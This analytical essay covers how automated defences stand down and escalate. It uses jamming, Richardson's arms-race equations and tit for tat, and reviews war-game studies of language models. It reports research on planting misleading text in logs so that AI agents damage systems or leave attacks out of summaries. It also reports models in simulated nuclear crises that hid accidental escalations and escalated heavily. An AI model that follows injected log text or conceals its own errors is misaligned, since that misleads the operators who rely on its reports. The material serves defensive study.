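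Slow recovery prevents early re-arming, but it also lets an enemy keep the weapon disarmed with brief, repeated jamming, a problem his reply doesn't address. Suppose a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean data to regain permission, and the enemy jams it for one second in every 30. The weapon never gets 30 clean seconds in a row, so it never regains permission, although the enemy is jamming only about 3% of the time. If permission returned immediately, the weapon would have it for the other 97%. By Oktenli's own account, intermittent interference can also be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

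One compromise is to require clean data for 25 of the last 30 seconds, which would tolerate short interruptions. An enemy could then feed the weapon up to five seconds of false data in that time, so another check would have to catch it.

### Data that the attacker can write

If a defensive system stands down based on evidence, attackers supply some of that evidence. Security logs record the web addresses, file names and usernames that visitors send, and an intruder can choose that text to mislead the people or software reading the logs. This matters more now that organisations use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read logs and act on them.

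Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested AI agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. They showed that outsiders with no prior knowledge of the target could plant misleading error data that led the agents to damage the systems they managed. They also built a filter that removes user-supplied text, which this kind of diagnosis uses very little. In their experiments, the filter reliably blocked the attacks without affecting the agents' normal work.

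Filtering is harder in security work, because the attacker's text is often the evidence. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on artificial log entries containing text meant to hide an attack. The text worked 26.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.8% of the time with the strongest of the four setups tested, averaged over several kinds of text and three tasks. One kind of text never worked, while another succeeded in 96% of summaries made without safeguards.

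In those summaries, the model usually left the attack out or played it down, and seldom called it harmless. An automatic stand-down that treated a summary without warnings as an all-clear would therefore release the attacker. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the data behind any judgement that an event is harmless, and blocking it from recommending no action unless a program can check the evidence.

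The test covered one model, now old, and attackers who could not adjust their text after seeing how the model responded. Newer models may resist such text better, but determined attackers may also succeed more often. Requiring evidence to last across several readings helps. If each reading were independent, three misleading readings in a row would get past the strongest safeguard only about 0.16% of the time. In practice they would not be independent, because text that fools a model once may well fool it again.

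Even without planted text, AI investigators miss many of an attacker's actions. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 370 cases based on reports of real, sophisticated intrusions. On average, the models collected enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could have revealed, and the citations in their reports supported only 25.0%.

Such a tool is more useful for starting a defence than for ending one. If an intruder has taken five actions, and the model has an independent 44.3% chance of finding each, it finds at least one about 95% of the time, which is enough to raise the alarm. It finds all five only about 2% of the time. A defender needs to know about all five before standing down, because any action the model missed might let the intruder back in.

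### What the remedies cost

A defender could keep the dwell time secret or make it random. Suppose a company watches its network closely after a break-in. If the watch always lasts 15 days, an intruder who knows this can act safely on day 16. If it lasts a random time of up to 30 days, still averaging 15, an intruder who acts on day 16 has a 47% chance of being under close watch, and he would have to wait until day 27 to cut that to 10%. But one in ten of these random watches would end within three days.

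Randomising how long a defence lasts helps little when the attacker can check without penalty whether it has ended. An attacker who keeps trying a login page will soon find that a block is over, so random blocks averaging 15 minutes, each triggered by five wrong guesses, would still allow about 480 guesses a day. Keeping the rule secret also helps little, because he can often learn it by locking an account of his own. Both measures also harm honest users, because nobody can tell them when they will get back in.

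Independent sensors make a false all-clear harder to produce. They are especially useful when a defence blinds its own detectors. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on a simulated company network in which this happened. When the defending agent blocked a machine, it also cut off the machine's security alerts, so it could no longer see what the machine was doing. A separate sensor on the network might have kept monitoring the machine, but it would have been more equipment to buy and maintain.

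Sensors are independent in this sense only if the attacker can't write to both. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the data a cloud provider records from the data visitors supply, and treating the visitors' data as untrusted. Two AI models reading the same log would add much less protection than two independent sensors. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of agents that learn by trial and error, reports that attacks designed against one learning method can also work on others.

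The attacker's task also depends on how many sensors must agree that the threat is gone. If a system has three sensors and all must agree, the attacker has to fool all three to make it stand down but only has to disturb one to keep it engaged. If one is enough, the reverse is true. If two must agree, the attacker has to tamper with two in either case.

An authenticated all-clear is a release signal that the system can trace to an authorised sender, usually with a cryptographic key. It should also include a random number that the system issued for that episode, so that an attacker can't record an old all-clear and send it again. NIST calls this replay resistance. This method requires protecting and replacing the keys, and it depends on a link that an attacker can cut. If the system has no other way to release, cutting the link leaves it latched in its engaged state.

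Authentication proves who sent the signal, but the sender may still be wrong or worn down. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, which send someone so many login requests that they approve one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts a method in which users only compare two codes and press approve, and requires them to transfer a code from one device to the other. It also advises sites to limit how many requests they send. An operator who received a reset request every few minutes all night would need similar protection. A defender can also require someone to be physically present for a reset, which rules out remote attackers but may mean sending staff to every machine.

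Partial release limits both kinds of attack. According to NIST security requirements reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, an organisation can restrict an account instead of locking it completely. A customer might then be able to view old orders but not place new ones. An attacker who guessed the password would gain less, and one who triggered the restriction on purpose would do less harm.

A site can also block strangers while letting the owner in. *DALock* (2020) mentions storing a small file on the user's device so that the site can recognize it at the next login. The site could then ignore, for that device, a lock that an attacker had set off elsewhere. The owner would still be locked out on a borrowed computer, and anyone who stole the device would also get past the lock. OWASP suggests letting people log in through the forgotten-password process while their account is locked. That usually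 means sending a link by email, so anyone who can read the owner's email could get into the account too.

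## Two automatic defences facing each other

An attacker who exploits a release condition does so on purpose, but two automatic defences can fight each other even when neither side wants to. Each system engages because the other has just engaged, so the exchange can continue long after its original cause has gone.

This only happens with defences that hit back, such as artillery that returns fire, drones that strike intruders at their base, and programs that break into the computers attacking them. The danger arises when one side's engagement looks like an attack to the other. Two Phalanx guns could face each other without trouble, because a gun that only shoots at incoming missiles gives the other nothing to shoot at. A firewall that blocks an address doesn't attack it either.

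### How an exchange sustains itself

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, devised a pair of equations for arms races in the first half of the 20th century. They can also describe two batteries, North and South, that automatically return fire across a border. If North fires *x* shells a minute and South fires *y*, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax*

d*y*/d*t* = *mx* − *by*

Here *k* and *m* measure how strongly each battery reacts to the other's fire, and *a* and *b*, their rates of standing down, measure how quickly each battery's fire dies away when nothing renews it. Richardson's equations also had a constant for each side's grievances. Leaving these constants out treats the original dispute as over, with only the batteries' reactions to each other remaining.

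The firing dies away only if *ab* is greater than *km*. If South fired steadily, North's fire would settle at *k*/*a* times South's, and South's fire in response would be *m*/*b* times North's. When the product of these two ratios is less than one, South's response is weaker than its original fire.

Suppose that *k* and *m* are both 0.5 per minute, and *a* and *b* are both 0.6 per minute. Each side then answers steady fire with about 83% as much, and the combined rate of fire halves in about 7 minutes. If South latches, so that *b* is zero, the rate of fire soon starts doubling about every 2.5 minutes. The table shows the shells fired per minute after a false alarm starts North firing at ten per minute.

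| Minutes | North, if both stand down | South, if both stand down | North, if South latches | South, if South latches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 41 | 73 |

Even when both sides stand down, the exchange lasts much longer than the false alarm alone would have. If South had not fired back, North's fire would have halved every 1.2 minutes.

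With South latched, North can't end the exchange by standing down faster, because *ab* is zero for any *a*. If North stood down ten times as quickly, the firing would still grow, doubling about every 17 minutes. North could stop the growth by not reacting at all. Its own fire would then fade, and South's would level off at about eight shells a minute until somebody reset its system. A slow stand-down is much better than none. If North's stand-down rate is 0.6, South's only has to exceed 0.42 for the firing to die away.

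The equations leave out a great deal, including limits on ammunition. With South latched, they predict that after 20 minutes the two batteries will be firing more than 1,900 shells a minute between them, which would soon empty any magazine. They also ignore delays and assume that each side sees exactly what the other is doing. Real systems also have thresholds below which they don't react, and these can help. If neither battery reacted to fewer than two shells a minute, the first exchange in the table would lose its feedback after about nine minutes and then fade quickly.

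Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. This is a serious weakness in a model of governments, which sometimes deliberate, but it matters less for two programs following fixed rules. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured *k* or *a* for a pair of real automated defences.

### Red lines written into software

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine such an exchange on a global scale in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which describes several ways AI might lead to the death of all or nearly all humans. They present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, so the scenario below is not evidence that anything like it will happen.

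It begins when automation makes countries more self-sufficient. They trade less, so each has less to lose from a war with the others. Armies replace soldiers with drones and then hand control of the drones to AI, because no human staff could direct tens of millions of them. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening their "red lines" and programming them into the fleets. A fleet then attacks automatically as soon as the other side crosses a red line.

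At first these rules cover few situations, but the counterattacks are excessive. One violation triggers a response that crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and so on. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult and fear their own people will think them weak. The machines keep fighting even as the populations on both sides die.

In Richardson's terms, excessive counterattacks make *k* and *m* large, while leaders who can't or won't back down keep *a* and *b* near zero. That combination would be unstable. But the scenario assumes that every major power would build such a system and that governments would keep fearing embarrassment more than extinction. The second assumption is especially hard to believe, since governments have often backed down when they had much less to lose.

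In a milder case, which is easier to imagine, two countries might fight across a disputed border for a few days without either government having ordered it. Fear of looking weak could strongly discourage both leaders from ordering a retreat. If the countries had agreed beforehand on when their systems would cease fire, neither leader would have to give that order.

### One mistake and its echo

Some writers see automatic retaliation as a way to keep the peace. Feldman and colleagues suggest that counterattacks may be an appropriate defence against cyberattacks and may draw the other side into cooperating. They cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that answering like with like was a robust strategy. They also note that governments decide too slowly to respond to cyberattacks in this way, which pushes designers towards automation. They don't consider what happens when one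 of the attacks is a mistake.

Axelrod's result comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players independently choose whether to hold fire or attack. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both hold fire and 1 point if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 points and the victim none. Attacking scores more in any single round, but over many rounds both players do better if they both hold fire. The tit for tat strategy holds fire in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move.

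Two players using tit for tat never fight unless something goes wrong. The table shows what happens if North attacks by mistake in the second round. The last two columns show a "contrite" version of the strategy, in which a player who attacked without cause doesn't answer the retaliation.

| Round | North, tit for tat | South, tit for tat | North, contrite | South, contrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
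| 1 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 2 | Attacks by mistake | Holds fire | Attacks by mistake | Holds fire |
| 3 | Holds fire | Attacks | Holds fire | Attacks |
| 4 | Attacks | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 5 | Holds fire | Attacks | Holds fire | Holds fire |

Under plain tit for tat, one mistake makes the two players take turns retaliating until another mistake occurs, even though both are following the rule correctly. The second mistake may end the retaliation or leave both players attacking in every round. In the long run, each player attacks half the time, however rare the mistakes are, and the average score falls from 3 points a round to 2.25.

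A generous player ends the echo by letting some attacks pass. If both players ignore one attack in four at random, a mistake leads to three retaliations on average before peace returns. Ignoring more attacks would shorten the exchange, but with these scores, an opponent could exploit a player who ignored more than a third of them. By attacking every other round, the opponent would average more than the 3 points a round available from peace.

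Contrition ends the exchange after a single retaliation but still requires a response to deliberate attacks. North can hold fire in the fourth round because it identifies South's attack as retaliation for North's own mistake. If South had attacked without cause, North would have retaliated as usual.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov, a strategy that changes its choice whenever its last score was low. The paper used tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations in which successful strategies spread. A generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to mistakes. Against players who had adapted, a contrite tit for tat was even more effective, restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. One weakness is that it holds fire every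 other round against an opponent who always attacks.

#### Contrition as a retraction

To show contrition in this game, North has to hold fire while South attacks, and it loses points by doing so. An apology alone would not count. Contrition therefore lets North take back its part in the quarrel even after its shell has landed, though it can't undo the damage from that first attack.

An automated defence could do something similar by telling the other side when it found that one of its engagements was false, and treating the next attack as a reply to that mistake. It would not strike back, but it could still shoot down the incoming weapons, because the other player in the game resumes peace when its opponent does not strike back, whether or not the retaliation did any damage. This restraint would need to cover only a limited response for a limited time, or the other side could use one false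 engagement as an excuse for a full attack.

Contrition requires a system to detect its own error. The errors that Wu and Axelrod studied were slips in carrying out a choice, as when a player means to hold fire and attacks instead. A Patriot battery that launches at a false track has misread its sensor data, so it will treat any retaliation as a second attack. It can't apply contrition until other evidence shows that the track was false. Generosity is less efficient but doesn't need that evidence, so a system that can't reliably detect its own mistakes would do better to leave an occasional attack unanswered.

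### A threat that switches itself off

Deterrence strategists may object to both remedies because an enemy has less to fear from attacking a country that sometimes ignores attacks or has promised to stop retaliating. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued in the 1960s that a country can make a threat more credible by limiting its future choices. If the country can still back down, an enemy may attack in the hope that it will.

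Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, took this idea to its limit with an imaginary "doomsday machine". A computer would detect an attack and automatically destroy all human life, and nobody could stop it. The threat would be about as credible as a threat can be. Kahn still thought the machine unacceptable, because nobody could control it after an error.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. A threat would lose some of that credibility if the system could stand down automatically.

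But deterring an attack and ending one are different tasks. Suppose an attacker gains 10 points for each hour he attacks. The defence's retaliation takes 8 points from him in the first hour and 16 in each hour after that. The table shows his total under three rules for ending the retaliation.

| When the retaliation ends | He attacks for one hour | He attacks for two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody resets it after three hours | −30 | −20 |
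| As soon as he stops | +2 | −4 |
| Fifteen minutes after he stops | −2 | −8 |

The latched defence deters an attacker best. But if he has already started, perhaps by mistake, he loses less by continuing for another hour than by stopping, because stopping doesn't spare him any punishment. As the strategists would expect, immediate release lets an attacker gain from an hour-long raid. With a dwell time of 15 minutes, no attack benefits him, and if he has already begun, he does best to stop.

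Schelling made a similar point about threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Someone who threatens to shoot if you take another step must also convince you that he won't shoot if you stop. Otherwise you have no reason to obey. A promise to stand down can therefore make a threat more effective, provided the retaliation lasts long enough to make a short attack unprofitable.

The example assumes an attacker who knows the rule and adds up his gains and losses correctly. It also assumes that the defender survives the first hour and can tell when the attacker has stopped. If the attack could destroy the defence before it retaliated, the timing of the release would hardly matter.

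### Standing down together

The other part of the objection is that the side that stands down first is exposed. If North switches off its battery and South does not, South can fire without fear of return fire.

North can reduce this risk by standing down its retaliatory fire against South while continuing to intercept incoming shells. This is hard to exploit and gives South no attack to respond to. It works less well if interceptors are scarce or unreliable. It may also alarm South, because a side with good enough interceptors could attack and then block the retaliation.

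The two sides can also stand down in small steps. If each has ten launchers and they take turns switching off one, the side that goes first is briefly at nine against ten. A side that cheats gains little, and the other can stop or reverse its own steps. Later steps are more dangerous, because one launcher against two is a much larger disadvantage, and none against one is worse still. The sides could leave a few launchers on, or take the last steps at the same time.

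With simultaneous steps, neither side has to go first, and Richardson's equations suggest they could be very effective. If both rates of fire are zero at the same time, they stay there, even if one side has a latch. If only one side stops, the other's fire starts it again.

Arranging a simultaneous pause during a fight is difficult, though. Suppose North proposes to stop at noon and South agrees. South can't be sure its agreement arrived, so it wants a confirmation, and then North can't be sure the confirmation arrived. Over a link that may lose messages, no number of confirmations makes both sides certain. The two sides can avoid this problem by agreeing on a timetable in peacetime. For example, both systems might pause for two minutes after every ten minutes of firing, and extend the pause if the other side has also stopped. They would then need only working clocks and a shared record of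 when the firing began.

Each side also has to verify that the other has stood down. Aircraft or satellites can detect an empty launcher or a battery driving away, and an observer from a neutral country can count the missiles in a depot. A battery's operating mode is much harder to check because it is a computer setting. A battery on standby may look the same from outside as one that will fire at the next track. Agreements to stand down will therefore work best when they cover what each side can observe. Even then, a side can fake a withdrawal, reload a launcher or drive a battery back.

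Inspection is also slow, and an exchange of fire between machines might be over before an inspector could reach the site. In the first few minutes, the only evidence that the other side has stood down may be that it has stopped firing, which is reasonable grounds for extending a pause but not for withdrawing the launchers.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have no record of two automated defences fighting a long exchange, so some study war games played by language models. The models play national leaders, who have a broader job than a program controlling a battery. But the games show how often an AI system de-escalated when its opponent, or its own side, had made a mistake.

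#### Model against model

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

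The game also produced accidents. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats, the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only that player knew the change was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

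Threats and attacks seldom made the opponent step back:

| What a model did | How often its opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|
| Took any nuclear-level action | 25% of 268 cases |
| Made an explicit conditional threat | 27% of 285 cases |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 18% in the main text, 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix |

Payne doesn't explain the two figures in the last row, but both are low.

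The accidents are the part of the games most like a mistaken engagement. They occurred in 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some reasoned that an accident could be useful because it made them seem more willing to take risks. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Contrition requires the side that made the mistake to acknowledge it, at least by its actions, and the models never did so in words.

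The games also give some support to the strategists' objection. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Claude and Gemini learned that they could escalate safely against it. But when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the game ran for its full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

That restraint also depended on having time. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A system that reliably stands down in an open-ended test may therefore behave very differently when it faces a deadline and expects to lose.

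#### Why the scoring matters

The rules explain part of this. In each turn, the player who had escalated further gained territory, and a player who gained enough territory won. A model that backed down while its opponent did not was therefore bound to lose territory, so GPT-5.2's defeats mostly reflect the scoring rule. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one, players read that backing down would make their allies desert them, and in another that the side that struck first would probably survive.

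One of the unused options was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. Under these rules, a model that did so would have lost territory if its opponent kept fighting. The game had no option for a mutual stand-down that left neither side worse off, so the games can't show whether the models would have accepted one. Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are too few to establish how often each model would behave in a particular way, and he expected newer models to replace these soon.

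#### Experts and models after a misfire

Payne had no human players, so his results can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models in a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research, and divided them into 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

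In the first move, each team advised the American president on how to respond to a large group of Chinese militia boats near an aircraft carrier, and on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties on the boats. China either escalated in response or tried to keep things as they were, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

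The researchers classed some actions as aggressive and others as de-escalatory. The table shows how often each kind of team acted aggressively after the misfire.

| Team | After de-escalating in the first move | After acting aggressively in the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 65% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 73% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 100% |

Human teams that began by de-escalating were the most likely to avoid aggression later, but about two-thirds of them still turned aggressive after their own side's weapon killed or injured people by mistake. The experts differed from GPT-4 by an amount within the margin of error. They differed more from the other two models, though the margins still overlap slightly.

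The models were also poor substitutes for particular kinds of people. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated team members rarely disagreed. Longer simulated discussions tended to make the teams more aggressive, so the setup of such a game can affect how peaceful a model appears.

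This game included a mistaken engagement but no opponent who could react to the players' choices. The second move was the same whatever a team did in the first, and the game then ended, so nobody could learn whether holding back would have calmed China. The game therefore can't test generosity or contrition, which work by changing what the other side does next. A better test would let people and models play against opponents who respond, include accidents that the players can admit to, and let both sides stand down together without losing points.
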